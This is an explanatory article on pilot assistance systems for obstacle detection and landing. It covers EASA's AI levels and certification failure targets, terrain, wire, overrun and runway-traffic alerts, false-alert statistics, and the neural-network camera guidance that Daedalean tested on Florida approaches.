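# AI assistance for pilots in obstacle detection and landing: design, certification and responsibility

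## What do these systems do, and who is in charge of the aircraft?

Pilot assistance systems for obstacle detection and landing are cockpit equipment that helps a crew avoid the ground, masts, wires and other traffic, and land on the right runway with enough room to stop. Airliners have carried automatic ground-proximity warnings since the 1970s, and radio guidance to the runway for even longer. Nearly all of this equipment follows logic that engineers wrote by hand. A newer group relies on neural networks, software whose behaviour comes from training on example images, and regulators are still writing the rules for approving it. In September 2026 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had not yet answered public comments on its proposals, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

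### An ordinary approach

An airliner approaching its runway in cloud is about 3,000 feet up when it has ten nautical miles to go. It descends along a three-degree slope at roughly 140 knots, which leaves a little over four minutes to touchdown. The crew follow the instrument landing system, a pair of radio beams from antennas at the runway. A cockpit display shows how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the centreline and above or below the slope.

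If another aircraft comes too near at this stage, the collision avoidance system can issue a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. The terrain warning system continuously compares the aircraft's position, height and rate of descent with a stored map of the ground and known obstacles. If the flight path leads into a hill or a mast, a synthetic voice instructs the crew to pull up.

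On a standard approach the crew reach decision height about 200 feet above the runway. Unless they can see the runway or its lights by then, they must go around, meaning that they break off the landing and climb away. Some fifteen seconds of flight remain. In that stretch, on aircraft that have the equipment, a voice may name the runway ahead, or an alert may sound because too little runway remains to stop on. (An alert is any cockpit signal that asks for the crew's attention. A warning is an alert that demands action at once, like the order to pull up.)

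Under aviation law, the pilot in command has final authority over the aircraft and responsibility for it throughout the flight. On an airliner, this is the captain, even while the other pilot is flying. The law's exact wording matters most when the pilot disagrees with a warning.

### Warning, guiding and taking over

Warning systems monitor for a hazard and alert the crew only when they detect one. The crew fly the aircraft, and a pilot usually has to carry out even a resolution advisory by hand. A warning system can fail to alert the crew to a real hazard, or it can give a false alert, warning of a hazard that does not exist.

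Guidance systems, of which the instrument landing system is the classic example, continuously show the crew where the aircraft is relative to the runway. The typical danger is a wrong picture that looks right, because a crew in cloud have little to check it against. A March 2024 EASA concept paper describes a newer system, by the Swiss company Daedalean, whose only external sensor is a camera on the aircraft's nose. It works by day, in clear weather, on hard-surface runways. The pilot selects a runway that the system has found in the image, and on the final descent the display shows deviations from the slope, much as an instrument landing system would.

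Emergency landing systems take control of the aircraft. The best known is Garmin's Autoland, built for small aeroplanes that often have a single pilot. A passenger can press a button to start it, or it can activate itself after the pilot stops responding. It then picks an airport, flies there, lands and stops. Airliners have long landed themselves in fog, but the crew switch the function on, watch it and can disconnect it at any moment. The crew also supervise Boeing's experimental auto-taxi system. As EASA describes it, the system receives a taxi clearance by radio, plans a route for the crew to confirm, and drives the aircraft along it. It detects obstacles with a laser scanner and stops, follows them or steers around them, while the crew watch and can override it.

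The same hardware can do more than one of these jobs. Daedalean's camera guidance is an information display while a pilot reads it and steers, but it flies the approach if its output is connected to the autopilot.

### Written rules and trained models

What a system does is separate from how its makers produced its behaviour. In a rule-based system, engineers write the behaviour as explicit logic. A ground-proximity warning contains, in effect, instructions such as "at this height, if the aircraft is sinking faster than this, sound the warning". After an unwanted warning, an engineer can find the line responsible, and a reviewer can ask whether the threshold was sensible.

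A trained model gets its behaviour from examples. For the camera system, people marked the four corners of the runway in many images, and a training procedure adjusted the network's internal numbers until the corners it produced lay close to the marked ones. The engineers then freeze those numbers so that the network in the aircraft is the one they tested. The method is attractive for camera images because nobody has to write a definition of what a runway looks like, which would have to cope with glare, worn paint and straight roads. Without such a definition, however, no line of code explains a particular mistake. Most of the cockpit uses on offer are visual. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists visual landing and the detection of other traffic and of runway incursions, which are aircraft or vehicles on a runway where they should not be.

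Most equipment in service is rule-based, including the terrain warnings, the collision avoidance system and the automatic landings in fog. As late as September, EASA (2026) described AI assistance to aircrew as something that the industry was exploring. The *Automation roadmap* of the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European Union's air traffic research partnership, states that simple tasks can reach high levels of automation without AI, but that complex ones are expected to need it. Even for an emergency landing, engineers know how to specify most of the steps, since satellite navigation supplies the position and a database supplies the runways.

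### The European AI levels

EASA sorts AI-based systems by how much they do and how much authority the human keeps. Authority here means the ability to make a decision without the other party's approval. The 2024 paper has Levels 1A to 3B, and EASA's more recent descriptions add a Level 0 below them. EASA's 2024 example for 3A is a person supervising a fleet of drones, and it gives none for 3B, so the table marks the cockpit examples at both ends of the scale as hypothetical.

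| AI level | What the system does | Pilot's authority | Cockpit example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct contact with the pilot and no link to a decision | Not specified | Hypothetical: a model that sorts sensor recordings for engineers to study after the flight |
| 1A | Helps the pilot to perceive or interpret | Full | Camera system that displays the aircraft's position relative to the runway |
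| 1B | Helps the pilot to choose | Full | Model that picks a radio frequency out of a controller's speech and suggests it for the pilot to confirm |
| 2A | Acts automatically, under the pilot's direction | Full | Automatic landing that continues past decision height, unless the pilot chooses to go around |
| 2B | Shares tasks and takes some decisions itself, under supervision | Partial | Virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew |
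| 3A | Decides and acts, with a human who can step in after an alert | Limited | Hypothetical: an aircraft that lands itself while a person on the ground stands by |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no human involved | None | Hypothetical: a trained model that lands the aircraft with nobody able to intervene |

EASA's 2024 scheme covers only systems that contain a trained model, so its levels are not a scale of automation. The agency explicitly leaves already certified rule-based algorithms alone. An emergency landing system built on written rules therefore has no AI level, even though it may fly the aircraft with no pilot involved. A screen that uses a trained model to draw a box around a runway is Level 1A. Each system has a fixed level based on the most it can do, and an applicant in doubt should assume the higher one.

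The level applies to the human and machine together, rather than to the neural network alone. EASA puts Daedalean's camera system at 1A because it only displays information and suggests no action. EASA expects the classification to rise to Level 2, or perhaps higher, if the same network is coupled to an autopilot. Kairós Aeroespacial, which makes a cockpit aid that helps crews compare options, told AVweb that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". Under EASA's definitions, that would make the aid a Level 1 system, provided it does nothing beyond helping crews compare options.

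The contentious step is from 2A to 2B, where the pilot's authority drops from full to partial. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, insists in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that "human operators must remain the sole decision-making authority". Taken literally, that rules out 2B and everything above it. EASA answers that at Level 2 the human can still intervene in every action and remains accountable for the operation, just as today. Whether that is enough depends on how useful an override is in practice. A pilot who disagrees with an automatic decision at 200 feet has about fifteen seconds to notice, judge and act, whatever their formal authority. EASA concedes that it will have to reconsider accountability at Level 3. The draft EASA (2026) released for comment in June extends its guidance to Level 3 systems, including operations where the human is remote or absent.

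### How equipment gets approved

A regulator wants to know both the AI level and how much harm a failure could do. Aviation's method for assessing that harm is much older than neural networks.

A manufacturer must show that each failure is rare in proportion to its consequences, whether or not the equipment is compulsory. The main rule for large aeroplanes applies to anything installed, including optional items, as the US Federal Aviation Administration confirms in *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The agency's guidance for small aeroplanes, *AC 23.1309-1E* (2011), applies the same principle even to the coffee pot, which need not work but must not endanger the aircraft.

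Engineers start with a safety assessment, listing the system's functions and asking how each could fail. They treat the loss of a function separately from a wrong output because the effects can be very different. A pilot whose camera guidance display goes blank on a clear day looks out of the window, but may follow a display that shows a believable position to the side of the true one. EASA assumes that Daedalean's system could contribute to failures rated up to hazardous, the second-worst class, and that linking it to the autopilot would make worse failures possible.

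Each rating then determines a permitted frequency and a development assurance level, which is how rigorous the regulator requires the design work to be. The usual scheme for large aeroplanes is as follows.

| Severity of the failure | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Development assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | One in a billion | A |
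| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; a few people may suffer serious or fatal injuries | One in 10 million | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or a much heavier workload for the crew | One in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | May be more frequent | D |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

The International Federation of Airworthiness traces the figure of one in a billion to an overall target of less than one accident in 10 million flight hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. It assumes that a typical large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could kill, and dividing the target equally among them gives one in a billion flight hours for each. Because the 100 is a round assumption, the result is a design target rather than a precise figure.

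Nobody can directly test for a failure rate of one in a billion flight hours, because a single aircraft would need about 114,000 years of continuous flight to log that many. For hardware, engineers calculate the rate instead. If each of two independent computers fails on average once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion, provided that no single cause can disable both.

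This arithmetic does not work for software, because software does not wear out and two copies of a program contain the same mistake. EASA explains that safety assessments therefore put no failure rate on software. They rely instead on its development assurance level, which sets how rigorously the developer must specify, review and test it. The worse the consequences of a mistake, the more rigorous this work must be, and level A is the strictest level. Neither failure rates nor assurance levels suit a trained model well, because it can be wrong on some images even when its developers made no mistake in the ordinary sense, so EASA has had to propose a further kind of evidence for such models.

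The FAA used the same budgeting method to set looser targets for small aeroplanes. In poor visibility, single-engine aeroplanes under 6,000 pounds had about one fatal accident from operational or airframe causes per 10,000 flight hours. About a tenth of these accidents came from failures of the aircraft's systems, or one per 100,000 hours. The FAA assumed that so simple an aircraft had ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each a probability of one in a million per flight hour, a thousand times the airliner limit. Heavier small aeroplanes have better accident records and so face stricter limits.

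It is somewhat uncomfortable that this method sets a more lenient target for aircraft with a worse record. In an earlier version of the same guidance, since replaced, the FAA argued that easier criteria would help get safety equipment into light aircraft. An owner who cannot afford a terrain warning system built to airliner standards may fly without one. In that version, the FAA accepted different software levels as well as different probabilities.

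The leniency matters especially for trained models. EASA has said that it will at first accept them only in items that need neither level A nor level B. This excludes them from the most critical functions on an airliner and makes light aircraft the easier place to start. Daedalean designed its camera guidance for light aircraft.

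## How do the obstacle and runway warnings in service work?

The warnings crews hear today follow written rules based on where the aircraft is heading and what lies in its path. Systems differ mostly in how they identify what lies ahead. An airliner's terrain warning uses a stored map, a helicopter's laser scanner measures the surroundings directly, and a runway traffic alert depends on the other aircraft broadcasting its position. Each method has a gap. For example, the map may not include a mast built last month, and a fuel truck without a transmitter will never trigger a traffic alert.

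### Terrain warnings on airliners

The ground-proximity warning systems of the 1970s had no map. They relied mainly on the radio altimeter, which measures the height above the ground directly below by timing a radio echo, and raised an alert when that height was too small or shrinking too fast. This works over gently rising ground, but in front of a steep ridge the ground below the aircraft stays low until seconds before impact. IATA, the airlines' trade association, says in its guidance *Performance assessment of pilot response to Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning System (EGPWS)* (2019) that an alert in the final five seconds leaves too little time to respond. These early systems also gave so many false and nuisance alerts that pilots distrusted them even when the hazard was real.

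In 1996 the American avionics maker Honeywell introduced an enhanced version, which kept the height checks and added a map. Such equipment is generally called a terrain awareness and warning system. Its computer receives the aircraft's position, ideally from satellite navigation, along with its altitude, pitch and bank, ground speed and vertical speed. It also stores ground heights for the whole world, known obstacles at least 100 feet tall, and runways at least 3,500 feet long (2,000 feet on some models).

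The software uses these to continuously project two envelopes ahead of the aircraft, volumes of air that should be free of ground and obstacles. The longer one typically covers about a minute's flying and the shorter about half a minute, or nearly 8 km and 4 km at 250 knots. When the longer envelope meets a hill or mast in the stored data, the crew get a caution, which calls for prompt correction rather than an instant manoeuvre. When the shorter one does, the synthetic voice changes to "pull up".

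Every landing is a descent towards the ground, so the software uses its runway list to distinguish a safe descent from a dangerous one. Close to a listed runway, the look-ahead envelopes tighten and the software also checks the aircraft against a minimum height that rises with distance from the runway. In Honeywell's older software, this floor began between half a nautical mile and one mile out and rose by 100 feet per mile. Software released in 2003 starts it a quarter of a mile out and raises it by 200 feet per mile over the first mile. One mile from the runway, the old floor was therefore at most 50 feet and the new one is about 150 feet, while an aircraft on a normal three-degree approach is above 300 feet. The change gives an earlier alert when an aircraft is about to land short, but still allows one to be slightly low without an alert.

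The record since 1996 is good for controlled flight into terrain, the type of accident in which a crew unknowingly fly a working aircraft into the ground. AIN (2008) reported that aircraft with the enhanced system had gone seven years and more than 60 million flights without one. Equipped aircraft have hit mountains since then, some with the alert sounding. Across the industry, IATA's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain* gives an average of 0.04 such accidents per million flights for 2017 to 2021, and Airbus' *Accident Rates* records none for the newest generation of jets in the decade to 2025. The most recent deaths were on an older type of aircraft, a turboprop, in a 2025 accident that killed 48 people in the region of the former Soviet Union (IATA, 2026).

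It is harder to say how much of this is due to the warning, because the newest jets also have better navigation, and Airbus credits both terrain warnings and the navigation displays of the 1980s. The accident counts are also small. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) counts 35.2 million jet flights in 2025, so a rate of 0.04 per million would mean one or two accidents a year. IATA's rate rose from 0.05 in 2020 to 0.08 in 2021, a year with only two such accidents. The 60 million flights without such an accident are better evidence because they were all by equipped aircraft, although the airlines that bought the system early may already have been safer.

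### Why helicopters are harder

An airliner spends only a few minutes of each flight near the ground, and nearly always near a listed runway. A helicopter may cruise at 500 feet, follow a valley below the ridgelines and land on a hospital roof. Under an airliner's warning rules, much of this normal flying would count as an emergency. Helicopter warning systems therefore use shorter envelopes, and pilots can usually select a low-altitude mode that shortens them again. This keeps unnecessary warnings to a tolerable level, but it also gives pilots less notice of a hill that is a real danger.

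The problem is worst on flights to oil and gas platforms. The CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, found that some helicopter systems cannot place even a large fixed platform accurately enough. Many other offshore obstacles move, so keeping a database current is impractical. A map of the sea adds little because the sea is flat.

The regulator stopped trying to improve the map and returned to the height and descent checks of the 1970s, with better limits. Its researchers used recordings of normal flights to set each alert envelope so that ordinary flying rarely crossed it. They then used recordings of accidents and incidents to see how early each envelope would have triggered an alert, and aimed for the longest warning possible without frequent alerts in normal flight. One solution the UK CAA examined compares airspeed with engine torque. A helicopter that is losing speed without enough power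 to hold its height will soon sink, so the mismatch appears before the descent.

The UK CAA reports that the new envelopes also worked for other helicopter types and operators and in simulator trials. In a March 2021 statement, the regulator put the maximum gain in warning time at 600%. CharlieOneSix (2021) reposted the statement on a pilots' forum in *Major safety boost for offshore helicopters moves closer*.

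The UK CAA records that manufacturers objected to the method because there was no agreed standard for turning flight recordings into envelopes, so nobody could verify that the resulting protection was adequate. They also said the envelopes were difficult to apply to everything a certified helicopter may do. The CAA replied that it had checked all the envelopes against both normal flights and accidents. The objection has some force, since limits fitted to one group of operators may suit only the way those operators fly. But the manufacturers then derived similar envelopes without the recordings, which is decent evidence that the originals were not a quirk of the data.

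### Laser and radar sensors for wires and masts

Maps and height checks are not much help against a power line strung across a valley. Many wires and masts are below the 100-foot cut-off that the airliner database uses, and others are new, temporary or wrongly surveyed. A laser scanner instead measures what is ahead by sweeping short pulses of light across the flight path and timing the echoes. An echo after 6.7 microseconds means an object is 1 km away. Software then groups the echoes into shapes, and a row of points with nothing beneath them is probably a wire.

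A wire a centimetre thick reflects only a small part of the laser beam, so the scanner detects it much later than a mast, and later still in haze. Fog and heavy rain can stop the scanner from working. Radar penetrates fog better, but its beam is broader, and a smooth wire returns a strong echo only when the beam hits it nearly at right angles. A helicopter approaching a power line at a shallow angle may therefore get little radar return until it is close.

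Forward-looking laser scanners such as the German Hellas have flown mostly on police and military helicopters. Other scanners, such as Leonardo's Obstacle Proximity LIDAR System, certified on the company's AW139 helicopter, cover only the space around the rotor and are meant for hovering beside a cliff or a building. The Leonardo system has a range of tens of metres, which is enough at a hover but too short to be useful in cruise. A helicopter drifting sideways at 2 m/s takes 12.5 seconds to cover 25 metres, while one at cruising speed covers that distance in less than half a second.

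A helicopter cruising at 120 knots must detect a wire from at least 600 metres away to climb over it, assuming that the software takes two seconds to confirm the detection and the pilot takes two more to react. If the pilot then pulls up with an extra 0.3 g, the helicopter needs almost six seconds to gain 50 metres. The whole response takes about ten seconds, and the helicopter covers about 62 metres in each of them. An obstacle detected at 1 km is about 16 seconds away, which leaves six seconds to spare. A thin wire detected only at 500 metres is eight seconds away, so the helicopter hits it. Slowing to 60 knots halves the distance covered each second, which is the easiest improvement available to a crew with a mediocre sensor.

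### Running out of runway

To warn of an overrun, the computer must predict where the aircraft will stop, since the position of the runway's end is already known. The brakes have to remove the aircraft's kinetic energy, which grows with the square of its speed, so the ground roll is roughly the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration.

An airliner that touches down at 140 knots (72 m/s), 400 metres past the start of a 2,000-metre runway, and decelerates at 2 m/s² rolls about 1,300 metres and stops with 300 metres left. Landing 10 knots too fast adds about 190 metres to the roll, and touching down 200 metres too far along uses up another 200. The aircraft can still stop on the runway after either mistake, but both together make it overrun. A wet surface that cuts the deceleration to 1.5 m/s² also makes it overrun, even if the crew do everything right.

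A real-time system repeats this calculation throughout the final approach, using the measured speed, wind and height and the runway length from its database. If an alert comes before touchdown, the crew can still go around. After touchdown, it can only prompt them to use full braking and reverse thrust. The deceleration is uncertain because no sensor on the aircraft can measure a runway's grip before the wheels touch it. The system therefore assumes a standard dry or wet surface, and its warnings can fail on a slippery one.

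Airbus says its own version, the Runway Overrun Prevention System, is on 18% of the world fleet in 2025, and expects such systems to lower the accident rate. No evidence comparable to the 60 million flights supports that forecast. Large airliners that receive their first certificate of airworthiness from January 2025 must nonetheless carry an overrun alerting system to fly commercially in the EU.

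### The wrong runway, or an occupied one

Software needs only the aircraft's position and a list of runways to detect the wrong runway. It can speak the runway's name as the aircraft lines up, or raise an alert if the crew is about to land on a taxiway. Honeywell has sold such products for nearly two decades as add-ons to the terrain warning computer. These products and Honeywell's landing alerts are on more than 6,000 commercial aircraft, about a quarter of the fleet by the company's count.

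Honeywell's newer software, SURF-A (for "surface alert"), detects other aircraft through ADS-B, the radio signal in which an aircraft broadcasts its satellite-derived position. The software projects both aircraft's paths and raises an alert if they will meet on the runway. According to Honeywell Aerospace, the alerts come approximately 30 and 15 seconds before impact. On a normal approach at 140 knots, the aircraft is then at about 370 and 190 feet, so the later alert comes just below the usual decision height. Reuters' *Airport runway close calls spur hopes for wider adoption* (2025) describes a demonstration in August 2025 in which a Boeing 757 was about to land on a runway where a Gulfstream jet stood. The system announced "Traffic on runway!" and the pilot broke off the landing.

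Approval has been slow. Operational trials began in 2010 under an FAA contract, and Aviation Week's *Honeywell Surf-A Retrofits Could Reduce Runway Collision Risk* gave early 2026 as the target for certification. It also noted that the FAA had no guidance or regulation specific to such a product. By July 2026 the target had slipped, and Honeywell Aerospace (2026) expected FAA certification on several Boeing types to begin in the last quarter of the year and continue into 2027. Aeromexico intends to be the first customer, with more than 100 aircraft. AeroSillage's *Incursions de piste* (2026) reported in October that Boeing is developing its own runway conflict alerts.

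SURF-A's main limitation is that it cannot detect anything that does not transmit, which includes many airport vehicles. *3 Phoenix Airports to Test Runway Safety System for Ground Vehicles* (Daleo, 2026) describes a plan by Honeywell and the city of Phoenix to study the alerts for vehicle drivers. CAPA's *uAvionix Corporation launches Surface Ops for airport vehicle operators* gives the last three months of 2026 as the date of the tests inside vehicles.

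No authority seems close to requiring traffic alerts of this kind in the cockpit, though several have taken a step in that direction. The FAA asked an advisory panel about technology to stop crews from using the wrong runway or taxiway, which Air Freight News' *FAA seeks new technology in response to uptick in close calls* called the first step toward a mandate. Insurance Journal (2025) reported growing pressure on regulators after a collision at Tokyo's Haneda airport and a near-collision at Chicago Midway. It also reported on a Japanese working paper on the subject for that year's global aviation assembly. *Bipartisan Senate Bill Targets Airport Surface Safety* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the US Senate's Runway SAFE-T Act would have the FAA review vehicle operations, training and technology. A bill from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) defines "collision prevention technology" as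 equipment that receives ADS-B and gives audible alerts, but a system for traffic in the air could meet that definition. The FAA's latest step was to recommend a procedure in November, in which charter and shared-ownership crews make spoken callouts when crossing a runway (AIN, *FAA Recommends Runway Crossing Callouts for Part 135 and 91K Operators*, 2026).

### Rare hazards and false alerts

Because real hazards are rare, false alerts can far outnumber real ones in all these systems. Suppose 1 approach in 100,000 has a real hazard, and a system catches 99% of hazards but gives a false alert on 1 approach in 1,000. Over 100,000 approaches, it will almost certainly catch the one real hazard and raise about 100 false alerts, so just under 1% of its alerts will be real.

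Catching every hazard instead of 99% of them leaves the share of alerts that are real at about 1%. Cutting false alerts tenfold raises it to 9%. For half the alerts to be real, the false alert rate would have to be 1 in 100,000, the same as the rate of the hazard itself. Under the original numbers, a crew who hear an alert can correctly conclude that it is probably false. They should still pull up, because a needless climb usually does little harm and flying into a hill can kill everyone on board.

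The example is more realistic than it looks. Honeywell analysed the alerts recorded on more than 18 million flights between 1997 and mid-2012. IATA reproduces the results in its guidance but has not verified them. The table below gives the causes of alerts from the look-ahead and runway floor functions. Its last column separates false alerts from nuisance alerts, which are correct by the system's rules but of no use to the crew.

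| Cause of the alert | Share | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Destination runway missing from the database | 44% | False |
| Aircraft's computed position wrong | 13% | False |
| Manoeuvring near terrain in visual flight | 12% | Nuisance |
| Altimeter set to read height above the airfield, with no satellite-based height | 9% | False |
| Errors in the terrain or runway database | 8% | False |
| Terrain data too coarse | 7% | False |
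| Satellite positioning anomaly | 3% | False |
| Actual descent too early, or flight toward terrain or an obstacle | 2% | Real |
| Altimeter error | 1% | False |
| Other | 1% | Unclear |

About one alert in fifty was for the danger the equipment is meant to detect. Most of the rest came from incorrect input data rather than faulty alerting rules. *À la Mode* (Darby, 2012) describes an example from the same study. At Kos in Greece and on Madeira, some Boeing 737s on a correct path to the runway repeatedly got alerts for being too low because another onboard system had miscalculated their deviation from that path.

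Good inputs make unwanted alerts much rarer. AeroSafety World (2008) reported under one unwanted alert per 20,000 flights for aircraft with current software, a current database and satellite positioning. With the hazard rate assumed above, about one alert in six would be real. The same article noted that many airlines had never updated the database since they got the equipment. Honeywell issues a new one every 56 days, so keeping it current is mostly a matter of diligence. This is the only remedy that reduces false alerts without making the system slower to warn or more likely to miss hazards.

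The other remedies all have drawbacks. One is confirmation time, where the software sounds a warning only after a hazard has persisted. If a sensor produced a spurious echo in one scan out of 100, and the errors were independent, the chance of three in a row would be one in a million. In practice the gain is smaller because errors tend to persist. A wrong map position, for example, is still wrong a second later. Each second of waiting still brings the helicopter in the earlier example 62 metres closer to the wire.

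Designers inhibit a warning function, or switch it off, where its alerts are usually wrong. Controllers often direct aircraft to fly 1,000 feet above the terrain, and the check on how fast the ground is rising used to sound alerts at that height. Honeywell capped that check at 950 feet, and at 789 feet within ten nautical miles of a listed runway. Above the cap, the crew depend on the look-ahead function alone. Designers sometimes relax an inhibition as the data improve. The older software ignored terrain less than 400 feet above a nearby runway, and the 2003 version lowers that limit to 200 feet where the runway and terrain data are good enough.

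Graded alerts give a caution first, then a warning. This lets designers accept more false alerts at the caution stage to give crews more time to respond, and reserve "pull up" for cases where the evidence is stronger. It also produces more alerts overall, and crews who find that most cautions turn out to be unnecessary may treat the next one as information only, not as a reason to act.

Spoofing, the broadcast of counterfeit satellite signals that make a receiver compute the wrong position, has spread around conflict zones since 2022 and can cause false obstacle and runway warnings. Hunt (2026), in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, cites an estimate of around 900 flights a day affected by satellite interference of some kind. When a receiver is spoofed, the look-ahead function compares the aircraft's path with the wrong place on the map. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite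 System Outage and Alterations* (2026) reports false "pull up" alerts even in cruise, and some crews responded with steep climbs that they had not coordinated with controllers. Because "pull up" takes priority over traffic alerts, the system can suppress a real warning about another aircraft during such a climb. Overrun alerts use the same position, and IFALPA (2026), the international pilots' federation, lists false overrun alerts among the effects of interference.

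The practical remedy is again to inhibit the look-ahead function, this time by hand. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024) advises crews to do this at cruising altitude, if their airline has approved the procedure. This loses no protection while the aircraft is far above the highest mountain. It becomes a problem on the descent because, as the workgroup reports in a paper for ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, the terrain system does not work correctly after spoofing even once genuine signals return. Crews who leave the look-ahead function off still have the radio altimeter and its height checks, roughly the protection that airliners had in the 1970s.

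## How does a neural network find a runway or an obstacle in a camera image?

A camera needs no signal from outside the aircraft, so camera-based guidance can continue when someone jams or spoofs satellite signals. A camera can also detect a truck or a light aircraft that transmits nothing. But a camera image is flat, and software has to turn it into a position. Engineers use neural networks for the hardest part of that job and ordinary code for the rest.

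The best-documented example is Daedalean's visual landing system, which uses a camera to guide light aircraft. The company studied it with EASA and then, from September 2020, with the FAA for a year. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the design and its test flights.

### From a picture to a position

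The camera takes six pictures a second, each 4,096 pixels wide and 3,000 high. A first neural network, the detector, searches the whole picture and draws a box around anything that resembles a runway. Conventional software then links the boxes from successive pictures into tracks. It offers a runway to the pilot only after enough detections, and it drops a track that goes too long without a new detection. Once the pilot selects a runway, the software cuts out the area around it, rescales it to a small square and passes it to a second network, which measures the runway's shape.

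The main reason for using two networks is resolution. A runway 45 metres wide and 5 km away spans about half a degree. If the camera covers 60 degrees and the software shrinks the whole picture to 512 pixels across, a manageable size for a network, the runway is only about 4 pixels wide, too few for any network to measure the angle of an edge accurately. In the original picture the same runway is more than 30 pixels wide, and a crop keeps that detail. Cropping also keeps the runway at much the same share of the second network's input at every distance, so that network does not have to work across a wide range of runway sizes.

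The crop also saves computing time. EASA's 2024 paper describes a 512 × 512 pixel input from a camera on the nose. The version that Balduzzi and colleagues flew had its camera under the right wing and used a 128 × 128 crop, about 1/750 of the pixels in the full picture. On the test computer, the detector could run only once every 1.4 seconds. Between runs, the software used the image's rotation to estimate where the runway had moved in the picture.

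The second network produces six numbers. Two locate the vanishing point, where the runway's edges would meet if they continued to the horizon. Three are angles that describe how the runway's lines lean and spread. The last is the distance in pixels from the vanishing point to the near end of the runway. Daedalean chose these numbers over the positions of the runway's four corners, which people mark in the training images, because trees can hide a corner, the near corners leave the picture as the aircraft passes over them, and a small error in a corner can cause a large error in height.

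Hand-written code does the rest of the work, which is geometry. If an aircraft is lined up with a 45-metre-wide runway and is 262 metres above it, the sidelines meet in the image at an angle of about 10 degrees. At 100 metres, they meet at about 25 degrees. The angle depends on the aircraft's height and the runway's width but not on the distance, so software that knows the width can calculate the height. If the near end of the runway appears 3 degrees below the horizon from a height of 262 metres, it is 5 km away.

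The same geometry makes the method less accurate at greater heights, so the guidance improves as the aircraft descends. Misjudging the angle between the sidelines by one degree changes a height estimate of 262 metres by 25 to 30 metres, but an estimate of 100 metres by only about 4 metres.

A single camera also cannot distinguish a narrow runway nearby from a wide one further off. The system gets the width from an onboard database, which also stores each runway's name, coordinates and slope. It therefore depends on stored data, as terrain warnings do, but if a runway is missing it gives no guidance, whereas a terrain system might give a false "pull up". If the stored width is 5% too small, the calculated height and distance are both 5% too small. Because their ratio stays the same, so does the approach angle on the display.

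Each picture gives a slightly different estimate, so a filter smooths the results. It predicts where the aircraft should be now, given the last estimate and a normal descent, then moves that prediction towards the new measurement, and moves it further when the measurement is more certain. To estimate the certainty, Daedalean runs four copies of the second network, trained from different random starting values, and combines each copy's own margin of error with the amount by which the four disagree. The filter reduces errors that change from one picture to the next, but it can't correct for a wrong runway width, which stays wrong throughout the descent.

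Finally, the software compares the filtered position with the chosen glide slope and displays the vertical and lateral deviation. It also draws the runway's outline over the camera picture, which gives the pilot a useful check. If the outline fits the real runway and the stored width is right, the position must be right too, whatever happened inside the network.

### The training images and the limits they set

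Daedalean trained the second network on more than 200,000 real images from 14 airports in Europe and the United States, plus over 30,000 synthetic ones. A trained person needs about 20 seconds to mark up one image, or roughly 1,100 hours for 200,000. The images are less varied than their number suggests, because one approach lasts about 90 seconds and yields some 540 nearly identical pictures. At that rate, 200,000 images correspond to fewer than 400 approaches. Adding more frames of the same landing does little to help a network recognize runways that were not in its training data.

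The restriction to clear days and hard runways comes with precise limits:

- Visibility must be at least 4 km, and the sun more than 5 degrees above the horizon.
- The runway's markings must be clear and free of snow.
- Guidance runs from 2 nautical miles before the runway to 0.3, on slopes between 2.5 and 8 degrees.
- The system does not choose between parallel runways, and Daedalean does not expect it to perform well when the engine has failed.

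On a normal three-degree slope, guidance ends about 100 feet above the ground, and the pilot lands by eye.

In these conditions the pilot can already see the runway, so the system's purpose is not obvious. Balduzzi and colleagues cite European figures in which 41% of accidents to small non-commercial aeroplanes happen during landing, and US figures in which more than 90% of accidents happen in good visibility. The second figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because private pilots do most of their flying in good weather. The stronger argument is that many small airfields have no landing aids, and that a camera can back up satellite guidance when interference makes it unusable.

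### The Florida test flights

The flight results that Daedalean and the FAA published date from 31 March 2021, so they describe an early prototype, not what such systems can do today. Daedalean fitted the camera to a Cessna 182 and flew it from Orlando Melbourne airport with FAA staff on board to watch the display. The aircraft flew once around midday and once in the evening, and each flight ended with a landing back at base. Over the two flights it made eighteen test approaches, to runways that made up very different shares of the training data.

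| Runway | Approaches in the training data | Test approaches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian 10 | 25 | 4, midday | Good guidance, but the system lost the runway for a few seconds during deliberately sharp turns |
| Vero Beach 12L | None | 4, midday | Good guidance on 2, no guidance on 2 |
| Vero Beach 12R | None | 3, evening, with severe glare | Good guidance on all 3 |
| Sebastian 23 | 2 | 7, around sunset | Guidance began 1.4 nautical miles out at first, then closer in as the light faded, but always beyond 1 mile |
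| Orlando Melbourne 9L | 4 | Final landing of each flight | Good guidance by day, none in low light |

On the first approach, the system's readings stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track for most of the way. This is encouraging but rough, because GPS was the most precise reference Daedalean had, and it assigned GPS an uncertainty of 10 metres. It did not compare the readings with an instrument landing system. A vertical deviation of 0.3 degrees corresponds to about 25 metres two miles out and about 8 metres where guidance ends, which is less than the GPS uncertainty. The test could therefore show that the system was not badly wrong near the ground, but not how accurate it was.

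The results on unfamiliar runways matter most, because nobody can train a network on every runway in the world. The system gave good guidance on five of seven approaches. The other two failed because the parallel runway came into view first and the system never established a track on the correct one. In both cases it detected that its estimates were too uncertain and showed no guidance. In a production version, Daedalean would have the pilot confirm which runway to use.

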